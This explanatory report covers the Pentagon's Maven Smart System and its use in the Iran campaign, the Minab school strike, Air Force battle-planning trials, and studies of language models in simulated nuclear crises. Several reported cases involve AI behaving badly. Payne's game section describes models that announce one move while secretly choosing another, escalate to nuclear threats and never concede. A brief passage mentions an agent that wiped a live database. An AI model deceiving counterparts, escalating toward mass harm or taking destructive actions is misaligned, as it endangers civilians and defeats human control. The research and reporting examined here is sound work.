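In May 2024, the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. By March 2026, every combatant command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

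The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. The doubling time follows from

doubling time = months elapsed × log 2 ÷ log (users at the end ÷ users at the start)

The number of users grew 2.5-fold in the eight months to January, doubling about every six months, which matches Palantir's claim. It then doubled in the eight months to September. Over the whole period, it doubled about every seven months. Mazol linked the latest growth to the Iran war, which began at the end of February, but growth was slightly slower in the eight months that included the war than in the eight months before. The counts are rounded, so this slowdown may not be real.

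Neither rate measures how quickly the military is handing over targeting decisions. The Marine Corps (2025) bought a licence that covers all Marines, including those in support jobs. It told its units to give all authorised personnel accounts from October 2026, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The software also shows troop records and the state of supplies, and Transportation Command uses it to coordinate the movement of forces. User counts therefore don't distinguish a Marine who checks a fuel delivery from an officer who approves a missile strike.

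Spending has grown too. The 2024 contract had a ceiling of $480 million, which the Pentagon raised a year later to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can order, not what it has spent. Its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year included a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another battle-management system.

A memo of 9 March 2026 is probably more important than any of these sums. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg used it to order the Pentagon to make the Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. The imagery part of Maven had held this status since 2023, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026), and the memo extended it to the software that the whole department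 uses. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that Maven was now as permanent as a Pentagon programme can get (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026).

CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across the armed services. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if Maven became the means of command for that plan. Staff could then do their targeting within Maven, which so far had generated targets and passed them to people for review. In his memo, Feinberg promised rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. But Probasco, in the same article, attributed Maven's rapid growth to how little structure it had, and wondered whether permanent status would stifle the innovation that made it popular.

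The software is also spreading beyond the Pentagon. In November 2026, the Coast Guard included Maven in its modernisation plans (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*), and Poland signed a contract for it (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Department of War, *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'*, 2026). When a ceasefire began in April, he put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days. Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike them. Israeli forces also used Maven in the war, according to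 five people cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

These figures work out at one target every 86 seconds on the first day. The average over the whole campaign was about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The running totals in the table show how uneven the pace was. They come from Caine's briefing, Phillips's *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (2026), and successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Most of the totals are rounded minimums, so the daily rates are approximate.

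| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Source of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | Department of War |
| Next 48 hours | 700 | 350 | Phillips |
| Days 4 to 13 | 4,300 | 430 | CENTCOM |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

Planners had much longer than 86 seconds to judge many of the targets. Caine said that the first strikes followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, and that the opening salvos hit hundreds of preplanned ones. This preparation also helps to explain why the pace fell by about two-thirds after the first day, although the staff had the same software. The supply of ready targets, aircraft and munitions limits a campaign too. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't separate the software's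 contribution from the effects of the force's size and the long preparation.

Many people also worked at the same time. Even if all review had taken place on the day of the strike, 20 people working eight hours each would have had almost 10 minutes per target on the first day and 28 minutes on an average day. The real staff was probably much larger, but the Pentagon declines to discuss how its commands use Maven, citing operational security.

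About 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", which Caine defined as targets that appear once aircraft are already in the air, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). That is about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. Staff could not have spent months deciding whether to strike a launcher that had just driven out of a tunnel. Maven's speed is most valuable for targets like these, and hurried reviewers are most likely to rely on Maven when assessing them. Judging how carefully people reviewed these targets would require knowing the time from detection to strike order for each one.

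The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets, 1,450 industrial targets and smaller numbers of four other types. These add up to about 7,500, leaving roughly 5,500 of the 13,000 targets without a stated category. The published totals also don't distinguish targets that Maven proposed from those that analysts had found without it. The Post's sources mentioned only hundreds of suggestions during the planning, though the system may have suggested many more once the war began.

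Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools sifted through data in seconds so that leaders could make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worried that people would come to rely on the machine so much that their approval became a formality. The strike totals are compatible with either account. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI wasn't running the war, although Stanley's demonstration had led people to think it was. Under the procedure, people chose the targets and gave the orders, which supports the official's claim, but the public has no evidence of how much judgement went into choosing dynamic targets.

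### Agent Network

Until recently, an officer usually had to open Maven and ask for something. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose AI agents don't wait for a request. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds" of a critical development, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk lists operational planning and "predictive targeting" among the intended uses. Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir supplies the underlying command software, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies technology to coordinate the agents.

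The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Its January strategy seemed more ambitious. Tom's Hardware summarised the project's purpose as "AI-driven kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The two descriptions can both be accurate if the software carries out steps such as passing on an order that a commander has approved, but they would conflict if it started an attack without a commander's approval.

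According to the Pentagon, Agent Network recommends and a person decides, as with most of Maven. But it delegates more of the work before that decision. An officer who asks Maven for missile launchers near a port has already chosen what to look for, whereas an agent that scans every feed selects which developments to show a commander and leaves out the rest without a person deciding.

Some critics doubt that agents can do this work reliably. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, a small unit of text, so Sikka concludes that it must fail at tasks that need more computation than its tokens allow. This constrains a single short answer, but it is less of an obstacle for an agent, which can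 break a task into many steps and leave exact calculations to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He was more worried about confident agents that run without a log or a person responsible for them, and mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" while the Pentagon develops and fields the network, but does not name who will do the testing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk of harm to civilians. Stanley's office could run the tests itself, but it leads the project and has promised to deliver it quickly. Testing an agent is also harder than testing a model that only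 finds tanks in photographs, because testers have to work out which events the agent should have reported but did not.

Other parts of the Pentagon are also deploying agents, and some let staff build their own. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

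## The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The building was on a US target list, and people have argued since about whether the Maven Smart System was partly to blame.

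Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Minab prosecutor's final figure is 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Many reports call the school a girls' school, but 73 of the pupils killed were boys.

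### How a school stayed in the target database

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces that still uses other buildings on the block. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, dates the school's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up between them, the watchtowers came down, and the school got three entrances that the public could use. Its asphalt now had the markings of a sports field, and its walls had blue and pink decorations. The school had also been online for years, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

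US records still listed the school building as part of the base. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, gave Central Command a target code that labelled the building as military. The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on staff to enter updates by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that Congress's auditors had flagged long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. Some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

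One analyst noticed the change at Minab and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

Old satellite imagery only partly explains the strike. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But a 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based on a Bloomberg investigation. An analyst looking at a 2019 image could therefore have seen signs of a school. The pitch alone might not have raised doubts, since soldiers also play football, but the new wall and separate entrances were harder to explain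 if the building was still part of the base.

Under US targeting doctrine, officers are supposed to use current data and consult every available source instead of accepting an inherited label. A military lawyer also reviews targets, but one who starts from the DIA's label will see a lawful target. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

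### From the list to the missiles

Erfan writes that the order for a large assault came in the last days of February and left staff with much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the school site. Staff used the software to prepare lists of proposed targets in minutes, which had once taken hours. Someone then approved the strike, but the public does not know who it was or what evidence they examined.

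Tomahawk missiles fired from ships struck between about 10:00 and 10:45, when at least 170 pupils were at school. Just Security describes three impacts, while the UN mission found that two missiles hit. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and phoned parents to collect them. The next missile struck that room. It is not known whether anyone assessed the result of the first missile before the next one hit, or whether the whole salvo was already in flight, in which case human review had ended at launch.

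### What Maven contributed

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) was the first detailed account of AI's role, and it largely cleared AI of blame. It cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists years before a war. The compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance, whereas the military was mostly using AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school.

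Much of this account describes what would normally have happened. The compound "would have been" on Central Command's list, and reviewers "would have" looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The account is useful evidence about procedure but provides little evidence of what the staff did that week.

Bloomberg's sources, who spoke in September, were closer to the events because they had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. They agreed that the military's records were out of date, but said that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Some had expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. In October, Bloomberg reported that the unpublished inquiry lists overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery among the causes.

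These accounts are mostly compatible. People failed to update the entry, and Maven then used it in the first day's recommendations. The accounts conflict on whether AI had any part in the failure. Bloomberg's sources are more convincing on this point, although they are anonymous and may prefer to blame software rather than colleagues. Those sources attribute the recommendation to Maven as a whole, so it remains unclear whether Claude, the language model connected to it, was involved.

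Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the staff were counting on Maven to find such deficiencies, each side was leaving the check to the other, and the military had delegated part of its verification without anyone deciding to.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg's account doesn't contradict him. Formally, this was the second step of delegation, in which Maven recommended and a person decided. The dispute is about whether that person, or anyone else, had checked what the building was.

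### Would slower review have caught the error?

Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At Minab, more time alone would probably not have been enough to catch the error. The wrong label survived for about a decade, through several reviews long before the war. By the account of Albergotti's sources, a reviewer with an extra hour and the same outdated file would have reached the same conclusion. Reviewers needed evidence from outside the file, such as a recent photograph or the name of the place on a public map.

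A staff of 20 could have spent roughly ten minutes on each target on the first day. Ten minutes might have been enough to find that evidence for a school with its own online presence, though other sites would need far more time. Planners also had months or years to check many of the fixed targets before the final rush.

Speed matters more in Bloomberg's account. Staff who spend hours assembling a list by hand have some chance of noticing that a building looks odd, and they lose that chance when software assembles the list in minutes. On that account, slower review would have helped if staff had used the time to question the entry. But people who expect the software to catch stale intelligence have little reason to look for it themselves, however much time they have.

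### One person instead of ten

The Pentagon used to employ specialists whose work included looking for civilians near a planned strike. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, launched in 2022, called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the military turned to AI in the team's place.

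No civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike. If each target took half an hour to assess, a team of ten specialists could cover 1,000 targets in just over six working days, but one person would need more than 62, or about three months. After the cuts, Central Command's one remaining specialist could still have examined selected targets, but not a hurriedly prepared list of 1,000.

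These specialists would have had a better chance than most reviewers of finding the mistake. A targeting officer checks whether a building in the database is military, while someone mapping civilian life around a base looks for homes, clinics and schools, whatever the database lists. The cuts are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the failure. The false entry also survived the three years in which the programme existed, and Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to decisions about the team's role as well as its size, so a full team would not have helped if nobody had consulted it. Current and former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year, but they were talking about US operations in general, not Minab.

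### Automation bias in a single case

Bloomberg's sources describe two forms of automation bias: accepting a machine's wrong suggestion, and taking the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well. Maven's recommendation may also have looked like independent support for the DIA's assessment when it only repeated that assessment. Before Bloomberg's investigation, Just Security warned that the software might have given an old misclassification a "false aura of analytical confidence".

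The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. That is hard when the recommendation and the official record agree. In the Minab case, a reviewer who saw both would have seen no conflict between them, and would have had to question the record without an obvious reason to.

The Minab strike shows that a wrong recommendation can pass through a process that requires human approval. It is unclear how much the reviewers' trust in Maven contributed, because they might well have approved the strike based on the DIA's entry alone. In 1999, 18 years before Project Maven began, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

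The case also doesn't show how common such errors are. One mistaken target among the first day's 1,000 would be an error rate of 0.1%, but the actual number of mistakes is unknown. Investigators and journalists looked closely at Minab because so many children died there. They may never notice a missile that hits a disused warehouse because of an equally outdated label. To judge how carefully staff reviewed the list, one would also need to know how many of Maven's recommendations they rejected.

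### Changes to Maven since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more publicly available information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

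These changes support part of Albergotti's argument. Software that compares a target with public maps might well have caught the school, and such a check is sensible. But the check also gives staff more reason to rely on Maven's warnings, so it is more dangerous when Maven fails to give one. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative intelligence database, so if it flags a school and nobody updates the entry, the same label can appear in the next list.

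### The unpublished inquiry

President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. Within two weeks, news organisations reported a preliminary military finding that US forces were likely responsible and had used outdated data, and Hegseth announced an investigation. By June, Trump was saying that "mistakes are made". The military has not formally accepted responsibility, though Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

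Cooper promised in May to publish the findings once the investigation was complete. In July, CNN reported problems with a separate intelligence review that would normally follow such a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says the review was delayed, while Crust News, citing the same reporting, says nobody had ordered it. An official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and blocked others from looking into the strike.

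In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack", and judged that leaving the targeting records out of date "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible. Just Security had argued earlier, on the evidence then available, that a mistake caused by outdated records would fall short of the intent required for a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. It thought a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, because prosecutors would need to prove only that someone had neglected a duty to verify. Under either approach, a person would be accountable for the failure, even if they had trusted the software.

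Members of Congress have asked about the strike and the investigation several times. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the role of AI in choosing targets and the limits on civilian casualties, and six Democratic senators asked how and why the strike had happened. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin wrote again in July. The same month, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported calls for the Pentagon to publish its findings. On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for the investigation's status and a release date by 26 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that the report had been nearly finished for months and that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections of 3 November.

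The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. *Minab'daki Okula Yapılan Saldırı Tarihi Değiştirdi* (Kalaycı, 2026), a report from Minab published on 4 December, still relies on the preliminary findings. The public therefore has no official account of what Maven displayed about the site, whether anyone ordered target vetting, or how long the people who approved the strike spent on it.

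## Tests of AI as battle planner and crisis adviser

The Pentagon has not said how many of Maven's recommendations were wrong or how often staff rejected them. Experiments can produce such figures because researchers set the problems and can compare the answers. The US Air Force has tested AI as a battle planner. Other researchers have had language models make decisions in simulated nuclear crises, or measured how people respond when an AI advises them on a security task.

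### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

In 2025, the US Air Force began a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each of the first trials focused on one, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Software companies write a tool for that choice with help from air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft during a fight. In the first trial, crews ran a combat scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new software, Executive Gov reports.

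In July 2025, DASH 2 tested AI tools for choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person trying to read them all in that hour would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. The tools therefore ranked their options, and a battle manager chose from the list.

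Officials have given different figures for how much faster the software was. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a factor of 120. He also said the machine generated ten options to the human team's three. The officials may have been describing different tools or different stages of the work.

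Ohlund said that the tools made errors about as often as people did. At one company, about 70% of the recommendations were valid, and he said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. As an example of an unworkable option, the general said that the software had proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. If a tool produced 6,000 options and 70% were valid, 1,800 would be bad, so somebody has to check at least the options near the top of the list. The general expected that a person would have to do this for the foreseeable future.

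### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

In the third and harder trial, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write whole courses of action, such as an airstrike with the refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming it needs. According to the Air Force's official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

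The Air Force itself judged the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes the scoring rules, the number of plans, or whether the judges knew which plans a machine had written. The Air Force gave a score only for the best tool, so the others may have come close to 97% or fallen below the human score. Comparing the best tool with a typical human team makes the machines look better than comparing averages would.

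Ohlund acknowledged that the conditions favoured the software. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, including protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators used unclassified substitutes for their usual networks, which are classified. They received about 20 pages of briefing documents and, under time pressure, forgot or misremembered some of the contents. The tools were also new to the scenario, but Ohlund pointed out that a computer does not forget what it has been given.

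Ohlund said the company behind the best tool had beforehand standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings so that the algorithm could use them. The tool's time of less than a minute does not appear to include this preparation. In a war, staff would have to repeat at least some of this work whenever new information arrived in an awkward format.

The simulation did not include weather, so organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. Cloud had caused a typical error in DASH 2, so the 97% is weak evidence that the tools have overcome that problem. However, Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the false outputs that language models sometimes produce.

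Together, these conditions make the result a good measure of what a well-prepared tool can do against people in an unfamiliar job, but it does not show that experienced planners get half their plans wrong. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on. Building on a tool's output is probably closer to how staff would use it, but the Air Force did not separately score plans that a person and a tool had made together.

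### The trials of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force connected several tools in a trial called MASH. The first recommended ways to deal with a target, the second ranked the forces that could carry them out, and the third added supporting forces, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that it could now finish five or six with the tool. Some of this gain may have come from a week's practice, a problem in any trial that tests the same crew first without the software and then with it.

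A chain of tools can also pass on mistakes. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only about 73% of the time. A person checking the result of each step could catch some errors but would slow the process. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way and that early trends resembled those of the previous trials.

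The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, by Henley, describes another DASH in July, in which tools recommended actions against targets and wrote courses of action. The official results it reports include no viability scores, so the 97% from 2025 remains the best-known figure. Ohlund said that the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must make decisions "when there is no perfect answer". This will make the trials more realistic but harder to score, because judges who can establish whether an aircraft has enough fuel may still disagree about whether a commander should have taken a risk.

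### Language models in charge of a nuclear crisis

Whether to escalate a conflict is an extreme example of a question with no agreed answer. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries and found that most of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when details of the scenario changed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

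In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

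The models chose from a ladder of 30 moves, which ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions of the moves, but Payne gave each one a score for the analysis. Concessions score below zero, and a return to the starting position scores 0. Nuclear signalling, which stops short of using a weapon, scores 125. The first use of tactical nuclear weapons, against military targets in the disputed area, scores 450. A threat of strategic nuclear attack scores 850, and all-out strategic nuclear war scores 1,000.

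At least one side reached 450 or more in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Payne reports this as tactical nuclear use. That may overstate what happened, because a threat of strategic attack ranks above the actual use of a tactical weapon, so a side that only made the threat would still count as having passed 450. In one game, Claude's written reasoning favoured such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95% as threats.

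The next table shows the share of each model's appearances in which it reached or exceeded a given level. Each model made 14 appearances, including two in the game it played against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125) | Tactical use (450) | Strategic threat (850) | Strategic war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
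| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading about GPT-5.2. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 reached strategic war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower move, at 725 and 950, which the program raised to 1,000. Gemini was the only model to choose strategic war, which it did once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games and objects that Payne's totals include them. The objection is fair because the accidents could only push moves upwards, but they affected only about 7% of roughly 650 moves, so they are unlikely to explain why the models so often escalated this far.

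Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. In games with one, it crossed the threshold every time and won six games out of eight. Payne suspects that its training to be helpful and harmless made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. Because only particular scenarios had deadlines, he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have given a very wrong idea of how it would behave in games with deadlines.

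No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest action that any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times, in 6.9% of moves. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### What 380,000 answers add

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) has a simpler design and far more data. It contains 151 scenarios, 76 about a crisis that could escalate and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that receives the advice and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt five times to eight models from American and Chinese developers and collected 380,560 responses.

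In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends one of five actions: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

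The researchers also tested whether a more alarming description changed the advice. When they added that the situation endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly, by 5.4 points.

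Which country the models advised mattered more. In an otherwise identical situation, they chose a nuclear option in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference may reflect countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. When the models advised China, for example, a quarter of the explanations the researchers examined referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

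The differences between answers to the same question are harder to excuse. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The test shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation, so a product with other settings might be more consistent. But an official who asks a chatbot once would not know that asking again could produce a nuclear threat instead of a conventional response. A consistent model is also not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

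A model's caution in one area may not extend to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The multiple-choice format may explain some of this, since models that were allowed to reject all the listed arms control options proposed cooperation with conditions.

Nuclear weapons came up far less often in the benchmark than in Payne's games, where their use was almost unavoidable, but the two studies count different things. Payne counts a whole game if either side passes the threshold once. His games averaged about 31 moves, so if each move carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. That would explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in the models, the scenarios and the instructions, since one study asked for a recommendation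 and the other asked the models to win.

### Do these games say anything about real advice?

Many critics doubt that a game without real stakes shows how AI would advise real leaders. Payne's models could not die in a nuclear war, and the game gave them reasons to take risks. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post, reports an objection GPT generated when the blogger discussed the study with it: the models had leaders' roles, territory to win and no reward for making peace, so escalation was a way to pursue the goal they had been given. The prompts seem to have encouraged this. One leader's prompt included the words "this opportunity may not come again", and another described a leader as unpredictable. Models that follow such instructions may only be playing their parts well. No humans played the same scenarios, so we do not know how often people would have conceded.

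The same blog post objects that an AI would be more likely to help decision-makers, by finding intelligence and working out consequences, than to act as head of state. Payne largely agrees. He told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that language models already advise strategists and shape their discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Jensen and colleagues similarly argue that a model can influence the assessments and options people see even if people keep control of the final decision, as seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised.

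This reply establishes that it is worth knowing how models advise, but not that we can learn this from a game in which they play the leader. The benchmark is a closer test of advice, because the models make recommendations and get no reward for territory. But it uses single multiple-choice questions, while a real adviser could ask for more information or suggest consulting allies. It also has no human answers to compare with the models'. The inconsistency is a more robust finding than the rate of nuclear threats. Whether 10% or 20% is too high depends on the scenarios, but a user has reason to distrust any adviser that changes its recommendation when asked the same question again.

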